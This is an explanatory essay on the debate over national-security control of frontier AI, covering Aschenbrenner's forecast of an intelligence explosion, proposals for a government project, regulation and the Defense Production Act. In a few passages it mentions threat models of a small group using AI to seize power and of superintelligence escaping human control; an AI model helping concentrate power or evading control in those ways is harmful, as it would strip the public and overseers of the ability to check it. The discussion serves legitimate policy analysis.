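# Arguments for and against national-security control of frontier AI, and the prospect of an intelligence explosion

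## What is proposed, and what an intelligence explosion would be

National-security control of frontier AI means that a state's defence and intelligence institutions direct the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through anything from binding contracts to ownership. Private companies now build those systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, while Chinese firms such as DeepSeek trail them. Some writers think this arrangement cannot last. They expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI and make years of progress in months, and they doubt that a government would leave such a process to companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have its own AI project under way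 by 2027 or 2028, and he compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

Participants in the debate that followed often conflate whether AI progress will accelerate sharply with whether the state should run AI development. A person can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) come close to that position in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has twenty-two authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider a sharp acceleration possible and its dangers extreme, and they propose reporting, auditing and limits for companies that would still own what they build. A government could also have reason to take over AI development without expecting a sharp acceleration, for instance if existing models had become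 too useful for breaking into foreign computer networks to be left on the open market.

The answer to the first question changes the stakes of the second. If a year's advances came in a month, a rival half a year behind would be very far behind, and a legislature that needs two years to pass a statute would always be late. But speed alone does not determine who would handle the process best. Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will step in and also argues for the project, though he calls his main claim descriptive. A reader can accept the prediction and still think that Washington should not step in.

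### The terms

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting, step by step, the billions of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the system, which is why arguments about security so often mention theft. Compute is the computing hardware and the processing it supplies. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and run finished models, and with enough of it they can run a great many copies of the same model at once.

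AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as human experts. Authors define the threshold differently. Aschenbrenner writes of "drop-in remote workers", software agents that take over programming and other desk jobs, while Chan and colleagues mostly avoid the term and focus on one occupation, AI research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI progress could accelerate before either exists. The acceleration requires systems that are very good at AI research, and Chan and colleagues expect this work to be among the first that AI automates, because it is almost entirely digital and success is often easy to measure.

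### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), long before there was an AI industry. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, meaning one far faster than any before it in any science.

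I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), in a passage that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

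The argument gives a reason to expect improvement but does not establish how fast it would be. If each new design were harder to find than the one before, the machines would keep getting better, but more and more slowly. Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to connect themselves into one.

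Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This condition is weaker than Good's because it doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. They acknowledge in a note that a precise, testable definition is tricky to write. Two observers could therefore look at the same year of progress and disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

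Such an acceleration could come through hardware, if AI helps design better chips or manufacture more of them, or through software, if algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at a company and find a method that halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. The same chips can then run twice as many automated researchers to look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this software-driven intelligence explosion because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually depend on factories and construction that take years.

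Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level in AI research, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if running costs are similar to today's. The leading companies now employ thousands. Whether the loop would then speed up or die away depends on whether the extra labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Chan and colleagues say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

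### Degrees of state control

State control comes in degrees, and "nationalisation" poorly describes what most people in this debate propose. The weakest form is the voluntary commitment, such as those AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The government gets a public promise but no power to enforce it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, require companies to report on what they are doing. Chan and colleagues object that current frameworks either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside the companies or do not specify which indicators a company must report. They would have companies report, for example, the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the division of research spending between people and compute. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside certain companies,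 much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Some of their options go well beyond disclosure, such as capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period or preparing to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

Under a defence contract, the state is a customer with special conditions. Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with AI companies might come to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and it still sells civilian aircraft freely. A contractor can in principle turn down the work, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to compel production by requiring American companies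 to accept national defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders. The company still keeps its property and receives payment.

A consortium under government direction goes further. Aschenbrenner describes a joint venture between the cloud providers, the AI companies and the government. The companies would agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Investors might keep their shares, but the project would effectively belong to the national-security state. The last option is state ownership, in which the government owns the data centres, the weights or both, and may employ the researchers.

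Partial control, which covers the middle of this range, means power over companies through law, contracts, security rules or shareholdings, without a merger. Some authors call it soft nationalisation. Centralisation starts with the consortium, because a consortium merges the frontier development of a country or an alliance into one project. The order is only a rough guide to power, because a regulator who can stop a training run has more power over a company than a general who buys its software.

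### What happened in the Manhattan Project

Advocates and critics of a state project both base arguments on the Manhattan Project. It began slowly, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt heard the letter's contents in October and set up a committee, and in February 1940 the government provided its first funding, $6,000. University laboratories did most of the research in 1939 and 1940, largely with money from private foundations. In the spring and summer of 1941, two American scientific reviews offered little hope of a weapon in time for the war. In July, Washington received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for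 an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Roosevelt gave the go-ahead on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor.

Aschenbrenner blames the delay on incompetent and sluggish officials, and expects Washington to recognize the importance of AI just as late. He is partly right, since leading American physicists complained at the time that the committee was too slow. But the physicists were unsure themselves. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments the first money supported, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The situation changed in 1941, when officials received a specific plan from scientists they trusted and then found themselves at war.

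The cost grew quickly after that. The Manhattan Project was originally estimated at $148 million for the years to 1944, but it cost $2.2 billion over 1942–46, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine's study for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its most expensive year the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2025) translates 0.4% of GDP into roughly $100 billion today. According to Chan and colleagues, the frontier AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of GDP, than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes combined, which makes the comparison awkward for those who want a state project. Aschenbrenner expects that Congress will have to appropriate trillions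 for chips and power, but private investors have paid so far, so the case for the state has to rest mainly on security, safety and the chain of command.

The project's secrecy extended to Congress, though less completely than people often claim. Stine repeats the statement of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, that the congressional leaders who gave him a near-blank cheque in February 1944 "remained completely in the dark". The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson gives a different account in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 Statecraft interview. By her account, officials briefed a few leaders on the bomb and asked for $800 million, which Congress approved under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating government waste, asked about the spending and got no answer from the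 Secretary of War. Patterson (1945), a War Department memorandum, adds that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed sessions, and that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. But the War Department had a motive to make Congress look well informed, and talk of a large secret project need not have revealed its purpose. Most members voted for the money without being officially told that it would pay for a bomb. The secret was kept less well outside Congress, where the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* counts more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures.

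After the war, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The act made the Commission the exclusive owner of all plants that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the Commission title to the material itself and compensated any private owners. Companies could still operate government plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. The precedent is for civilian ownership, although the army and navy advised the Commission and could appeal to the president. Plutonium is also easier to own exclusively than software, because a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place.

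### Who holds which position

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion and wants the government to run it. Chan and colleagues treat the explosion as a serious possibility and would keep the companies in place under much closer supervision. Some who share the concern think the proposed remedy is the main danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state that sought a decisive lead would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. That year, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to seize power, a worry that applies to the heads of a state project as well as to chief executives.

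Others want little state involvement in AI regardless of the forecast. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades. On that view, there would be no emergency to justify a Manhattan Project.

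## The case for a government-led project

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had shared a safety document with outside experts for comment and the company treated this as a leak. In June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024) and, The New Atlantis reports, launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside it. His financial stake in the forecast is a reason to check his arithmetic carefully, and he shows enough of it for readers to do so.

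### From GPT-4 to a hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner measures progress by the growth in effective compute, which is the processing used to train a model, scaled up to account for improvements in algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the processing, effective compute rises by one OOM without any new chips.

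In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates how much effective compute rose between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute to train as GPT-2, or roughly 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Aschenbrenner adds one or two OOMs for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He then projects the trends to the end of 2027. Raw compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an OOM a year, which makes four OOMs in four years. His best guess is nearer five, a factor of 100,000, within a range of three to six. The higher figure seems to depend on the largest training clusters then under discussion in the industry, at $100 billion or more.

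Aschenbrenner uses the term "unhobbling" for improvements that do not fit on this scale. The chatbots of 2024 had to answer almost immediately, had few tools and could not work on a problem for long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the same underlying GPT-4 model went from completing 5% of its test tasks to nearly 40% through further training, tools and better supporting software. Aschenbrenner expected more such gains to turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague who could work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project.

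The forecast of AGI combines these trends. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size should then reach the level of the best experts, and he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is his test for AGI. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The trend lines measure the inputs to a model, and school years are only a rough description of its abilities, as he admits. A model that passes high-school exams may lack abilities that researchers need and no exam tests.

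Aschenbrenner warned that the companies were running short of text to train on, which could stop the trend outright. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He guessed that the companies would find a way round this, for instance by having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, but he saw "a very real chance" of a stall. He also thought that spending on training could not keep multiplying once it reached a noticeable share of GDP, so if the rapid growth of the 2020s failed to produce AGI, the wait afterwards might be long.

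The next step assumes that AGI exists and is put to work on AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the industry could run. He assumes tens of millions of chips, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips together could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He also assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore do the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips were set aside for experiments.

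Every number in this calculation is rough. It uses the per-token price of a 2024 model as the running cost of a far more capable one, because prices per token had held steady while models improved. It also assumes that a token of machine output is equal to a token of human thought. But the leading companies then had a few hundred researchers each, so even if Aschenbrenner's estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be several thousand automated researchers for every human one.

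He assumes that the automated researchers would get ten times as much out of each unit of computing, by making fewer mistakes, choosing experiments better and predicting results from small trials. He does not expect a million times the effort to bring a million times the progress, because the researchers would have to share the available chips for their experiments and might spend much of their time waiting. Algorithms were improving by half an OOM a year. Ten times that pace would be five OOMs in one year, which is a decade's progress and as big a jump beyond AGI as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

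The argument depends heavily on that factor of ten. Aschenbrenner bases it on his own judgement and on conversations at AI companies, where colleagues agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could save three to ten times the compute on most projects. If the true factor were two, algorithms would improve by one OOM in the year, which is quick but not an explosion. He considers several other possible obstacles, including that ideas get harder to find, and concludes that none is sure to stop the process.

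He also gives a slower version, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job takes longer to automate. AI would make research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026–27, at least three times faster in 2027–28 and ten times faster in 2028–29. His political timetable follows this slower version, with the explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to work out next how to control robots, then speed up research in other sciences, achieving a century of technological progress in less than a decade. He thinks the entire existing American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. This military prediction is his reason for involving the state, and it is also the one furthest from any trend he can extrapolate.

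### Why he wants the state in charge

If superintelligence can disable an enemy's forces, then it is a weapon, and democracies do not leave their most powerful weapons to private owners. In the fourth chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could seize control of it. He contrasts this with the courts, laws and professional norms of the American state, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, which have restrained the government's use of force for a very long time. He says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

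The comparison with the armed forces is partly persuasive. A general who wants to break the law needs thousands of people to go along with him. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive with superintelligence would not need his employees' cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of whoever ran a government project, so one of the restraints Aschenbrenner relies on would weaken just when it was needed.

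Aschenbrenner's argument from espionage is simpler. He doubts that any private company could keep its model weights and research secrets from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Doing so would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to quit, and physical defence of the data centres. Theft would also undo other precautions, because an American company's care does little good if a less careful rival has a copy of its model. Aschenbrenner says that security alone is, in a sense, enough to require a government project, and he thinks the discovery of spies in the companies is fairly likely to trigger one. Even if he is right about all of this, the argument shows only that the companies need help from the intelligence agencies and rules that they would never adopt alone. Defence contractors follow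 similar rules and remain separate firms.

The argument for merging the companies is that competition makes it harder for them to delay work for safety. Suppose safety tests on a new model are ambiguous and the prudent course is to postpone the next training run for three months. A company that waits may lose its place to one that does not. Aschenbrenner wants the West to be able to "spend" part of its lead on safety, and he thinks separate companies would struggle to agree to do so. A single project would have no domestic rivals, but it would still face competition from China. In his illustration of this dilemma, intelligence reports arrive during the deliberation that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A president would feel that pressure at least as much as a chief executive would.

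Aschenbrenner thinks regulating the companies might be enough if AI developed more slowly. But in the year he imagines, the situation changes every week, the measurements are unclear, and someone has to decide before anyone fully understands the problem. An agency that takes years to evaluate systems and agree on standards would be useless then, so he wants a chain of command closer to one that runs a war. This argument depends more on his forecast than his others do. An August 2024 article in Lawfare pointed out that if AGI is a decade away, there is time for technical work and diplomacy, and desperate measures to win a race by 2027 are unnecessary. A reader who accepts the intelligence explosion but expects it to take ten years should probably drop this argument and keep the one about espionage.

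Aschenbrenner proposes an inner alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt. They pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it on each other, or on anyone else without mutual consent. In the proposed alliance, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members would contribute their industry. Other countries would get an offer like the one behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with those that signed and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous applications.

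Only governments can make such promises. But they can also make them about companies they only license, as many do for private operators of nuclear power stations. The stronger part of the argument concerns enforcement. Aschenbrenner expects somebody will have to protect data centres against attack, harden the power grid against superhuman hackers, stop hostile states from building superintelligent weapons and shut down dangerous systems that other countries have released. It is hard to imagine a company doing these things, or the public wanting it to.

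### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, though much of his argument reads like advocacy. He thinks the government will take charge whichever administration is in office. He compares this to the US response to Covid-19. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a similarly sudden response to AI once something frightens officials enough, perhaps a system that hacks critical infrastructure on its own or helps a novice make a biological weapon.

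He expects them to form a joint venture on the Boeing model, which is looser than nationalisation, though he does not rule out that the military would employ the researchers. He remarks that this would be the most privatised programme yet tried for a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the danger had passed, the companies would go back to selling civilian products in an open market.

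Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to test because part of it is vague. He says specifically that the leading companies will merge, but he also says that the government will be at the helm "one way or another". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but counts state shareholdings, export controls and public procurement as nationalisation that has already begun. If those measures count, Aschenbrenner's prediction came true early, but by the autumn of 2026 there was still no merged project at a secure site.

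*Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024) raises a sharper objection, disputing that the claim is descriptive at all. On this view, telling officials that a race is on and that the national-security state must win it makes them more likely to act accordingly, so the forecast helps produce the dangerous world it describes. A passage in Aschenbrenner's essay supports this objection. He reasons that if the project is inevitable, an early start is better than a late one, because security takes years to build and a merged organisation takes time to work. This argument depends on the project being inevitable. If it is only likely, an early start might create a project that would otherwise never have existed, and the project would have to be justified on its merits.

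His argument is more modest than his tone suggests. He says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, a view he also applied to AI until he joined an AI company. He expects the US government's response to be both late and clumsy. He is "not confident" that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently, and says that perhaps nobody is up to the task. He leaves open how to organise the project, who should command it and what checks should bind it, though he suggests that Congress should take part and that the Senate should confirm the key officials. He complains that hardly anyone has worked on these questions.

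He recommends a government project because he thinks a clumsy government is better than start-ups that improvise. He says little about intermediate arrangements, such as keeping the companies separate under military-grade security, with a regulator who can halt a training run. His project may differ less from a strict version of those arrangements than his language implies, since the arrangement he prefers resembles defence contracting. The main difference is that he would merge the companies, which he justifies mainly with the argument about competition.

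### What a secure project would need

The proposal, which came from a former OpenAI employee, soon gained official backing. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, though the recommendation was not binding.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites the Commission among the growing calls for deeper government involvement, then examines whether such a project could work. Harris and Harris wrote it for Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national-security risks of advanced AI. Over twelve months they interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including special-forces operators, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders, and people who had run hacking campaigns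 for governments. They also toured large data centres with former special-forces operators to see how an attacker might get in, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices about what politicians would accept.

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They argue that the United States has no lead to lose until the companies are secure, because an advance in a private laboratory may reach the Chinese state before it reaches the Pentagon. They describe a scenario in which an American company comes close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's further work and lets its own firms finish building the system. In their view, going faster without better security would only help China.

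Harris and Harris want a new data centre with security built in from the start, since nobody can add it convincingly later. American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could carry surveillance or sabotage devices, and the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan. The project would need to screen its researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals, and Harris and Harris say that Beijing also exploits the family and financial ties of some American citizens. It would also need a working method for controlling powerful AI systems. Harris and Harris would tie the project from the beginning to operations that disrupt adversaries' similar projects, which is in tension with Aschenbrenner's hope of reassuring other countries by promising restraint.

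Harris and Harris acknowledge that the timetable is a problem. Construction of a secure data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, might have to start within months, while moving the supply chains to America would take years. A project on their schedule would therefore have to use suspect foreign parts. They reply that the danger can be reduced, though with hard trade-offs, and that many of the measures are worth taking even if no national project follows.

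They are also less sure than Aschenbrenner about the institutions that would hold the technology. He trusts the American system of checks because it has lasted, but they write that the traditional checks were not designed for such a concentration of power. They ask for new mechanisms, comparable to the nuclear chain of command, to keep any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. They also want a way for ordinary Americans to eventually get the benefits. They leave open whether the government should own the companies outright or put them under contract, and they grant that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible to control.

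Readers cannot check much of this. Many of the interviewees are anonymous, and redactions of random length hide parts of the text, including the description of the AI-powered "denial capabilities" that Harris and Harris call a key objective of the project. Specialists in espionage and sabotage are also likely to see many such threats. The interviews are useful evidence of how someone might attack a data centre and of what people inside the companies believe, but they are weaker evidence on whether superintelligence is near. One former OpenAI researcher disputed that executives underrate foreign spies. He thought the company understood the threat and had decided that better security would make it lose the race, but he said this was a guess. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's argument about competitive pressure is stronger than his argument that the companies are not competent to handle security.

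### Public ownership on other grounds

Other writers want the state to own AI companies and care much less about who wins a race with China. In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, proposed in a newspaper article that governments nationalise parts of the AI industry. In its introduction to a podcast in which the two defend the article, DBS lists their grounds as public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative". It also mentions a milder version, in which the public sector would hold a substantial part of the companies' shares.

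Their best-known argument is an analogy with nuclear power. Khanna (2026) summarises it fairly, though he disagrees with it, in *Who should own AI?*, a reply that The Business Times carried in July. Nuclear technology can power a city or destroy one, so states everywhere control it and bind themselves by treaty. Advanced AI might likewise run useful services or help someone design a pathogen or bring down a power grid, so it may deserve similar treatment. Baig and Annett add two points that Aschenbrenner does not make. The first is that a few firms are building systems on which whole economies may come to depend, and wealth on that scale turns into political power. The second is that the public has already contributed to the work, through decades of state-funded research and the data used to train the models, and could collect its share as a dividend, as citizens might from a sovereign wealth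 fund.

Khanna answers that a government can restrict access to uranium, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread through universities, public software archives and freely downloadable Chinese models. He also expects state-owned laboratories to be slower and less inventive. These objections work well against nationalising the whole industry, which consists mostly of small firms that build applications. They are weaker against government control of a handful of unreleased models whose weights sit in guarded data centres, and Khanna concedes that the nuclear analogy "holds some water" there. He concludes that the state must control access to the few systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

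Aschenbrenner also compares AI to nuclear technology, but he is mainly concerned with weapons and who may command them, whereas Baig and Annett also have in mind a dangerous public utility. In practice, a government that owned AI companies to pay a dividend would want them to sell widely and earn money, while one that took them over to protect a military lead would first restrict who could use the best models and might keep some off the market.

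The journalist Spencer Ackerman, a critic of the national-security state, argues for nationalization from the left. In his 30 October column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs cannot be allowed to keep. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model's release if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because the threshold sets when officials may step in, but it is reasonable to ask why a company should help choose the number.

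His argument hardly depends on an intelligence explosion. He says outsiders cannot tell whether the people inside the companies are building an extinction machine, inflating a stock-market bubble, or perhaps both. He would take the companies either way, because he thinks sovereignty is at stake, meaning whether the public or a few owners will decide about jobs, freedom and safety. After readers mistook the column for a bailout proposal, he reposted it with a new preface as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). In the preface, he contrasts his proposal with the French nationalisations of the 1980s, which paid the owners handsomely, and says that the AI oligarchs should get nothing. He names the Defense Production Act as the legal means. But the act lets a company keep its property, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscation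 on his terms would need much more than an existing statute.

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner would both take control of superintelligence away from chief executives, but they disagree about the military's role. Aschenbrenner fears private control because it excludes the military. Ackerman fears it partly because the industry is already embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, a process that Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture would complete.

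Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes public ownership if investors give up on the two companies, whereas Aschenbrenner's project begins when AI companies' success alarms the government. The government would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies that produce AI as a public good, and would separate product development from running computers. Public managers would run the development side much like the national laboratories. Congress would supervise it more rigorously than venture capitalists have, and the core researchers would not need to move to a secret site.

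## Government control short of a single project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of frontier AI quickly, once something frightens officials enough. Others expect the government to gain power over the companies gradually, through successive rules, contracts or shareholdings, while the companies stay separate and mostly private. They call this soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the United States is already on that path, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early step.

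Some of the people who make this forecast about what governments will do decline to say whether the result would be good. Chan and colleagues recommend particular powers without predicting that governments will adopt them.

### Why the companies might stay separate

The practical obstacle to a merger is the size of the industry. The Manhattan Project had no large commercial industry to absorb, whereas AI companies have raised more than a trillion dollars from private investors and employ tens of thousands of people. Some of the best research groups are part of larger firms such as Google, which build their other products around the groups' models. Taking only the researchers would damage the rest of the company, but if the government took over all of Google, it would also have to run the search and advertising businesses.

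A forced merger would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, and Anthropic alone was worth more than a trillion dollars at its stock-market listing price in November 2026. Shareholders would sue, and no existing statute clearly authorises such a merger. It would also require a large change in political thinking, since American officials tend to credit competition between private firms for the country's lead in AI, and the federal government has mostly moved work towards the private sector since the 1980s.

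On this view, the government has many other ways of getting what it wants, so it has less reason to overcome these obstacles. It can combine security rules, contracts and export limits until it has addressed its main worries, and keep ownership as a last resort. Most military technologies already work similarly. Electricity, steel and jet engines come from an open industrial base, and the armed forces guard only the last steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If an AI model is a general input of this kind, which an army combines with its own secret data and tools, the army can protect the data and tools and leave the model on the market.

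That comparison suits a general-purpose chatbot better than a model that is dangerous on its own. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, as "a separate national security moment". A foreign intelligence service that copied its weights could use them against American networks without knowing any Pentagon secrets. As more models reach that level, the argument that the state need only guard the final steps will probably weaken, though strict security rules for the companies might still be enough.

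The gradual forecast also has a weakness, because no likely future could prove it wrong if every reporting rule counts as a step towards state control. Most industries, including airlines, have regulators and government customers without being considered nationalised. The forecast would be more testable if it were narrowed to the claim that the measures will accumulate and begin to determine what the companies build, whom they employ and what they may release.

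### The available levers

Some of the levers exist in current law and others would need an act of Congress.

| Lever | What the government could obtain | Legal basis or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Information on training runs, safety tests and the protection of model weights | Title VII of the Defense Production Act |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue for an existing service | Title I of the same act |
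| Compelled contracts and allocation | Work that a company would rather refuse, or a say over who receives its services | Title I, with little recent precedent |
| Exclusion from supply chains | Removal of a company's products from defence contracts | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018; section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code |
| Security terms in contracts | Minimum cybersecurity and prompt reports of break-ins | Defence procurement rules, which bind contractors only |
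| Export controls | Power to refuse foreign sales of chips, and possibly of research | Controls on chip sales to China since 2022 |
| Licensing | Permission before a large training run or a release | A new statute, perhaps modelled on the approval of medicines |
| Shareholding | Dividends, and votes or vetoes if the shares carry them | General Motors in 2009; Intel more recently |

These measures differ in how much control they give the government over a company. A reporting rule leaves every decision with the managers. Security clearances for researchers, which the government can require for secret work, give officials some influence over hiring. A board seat or a share with a veto would give them a say in strategy. The US government went further in 2008, when it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

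Proponents of the gradual forecast accept that full nationalisation could still happen on a small scale. In their example, a biotechnology start-up has a model that makes it easy to design lethal viruses. The government responds by buying all the company's shares, requiring its staff to hold security clearances and banning similar research elsewhere. The purchase would be affordable and probably popular, and it would leave the rest of the industry in private hands.

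### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act is the strongest of the existing laws, and officials of both parties have turned to it when they wanted something from an AI company. The act dates from the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three active parts. Title I lets the government compel companies to take defence contracts. Title III lets it provide loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand production of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including the power to gather information.

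Biden's 2023 order, which his successor rescinded, used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Title I is far more coercive, and Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) separates two powers in it. The first lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Applied to an AI company, it would give the Pentagon priority access to the same service that other customers buy. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

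The second power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

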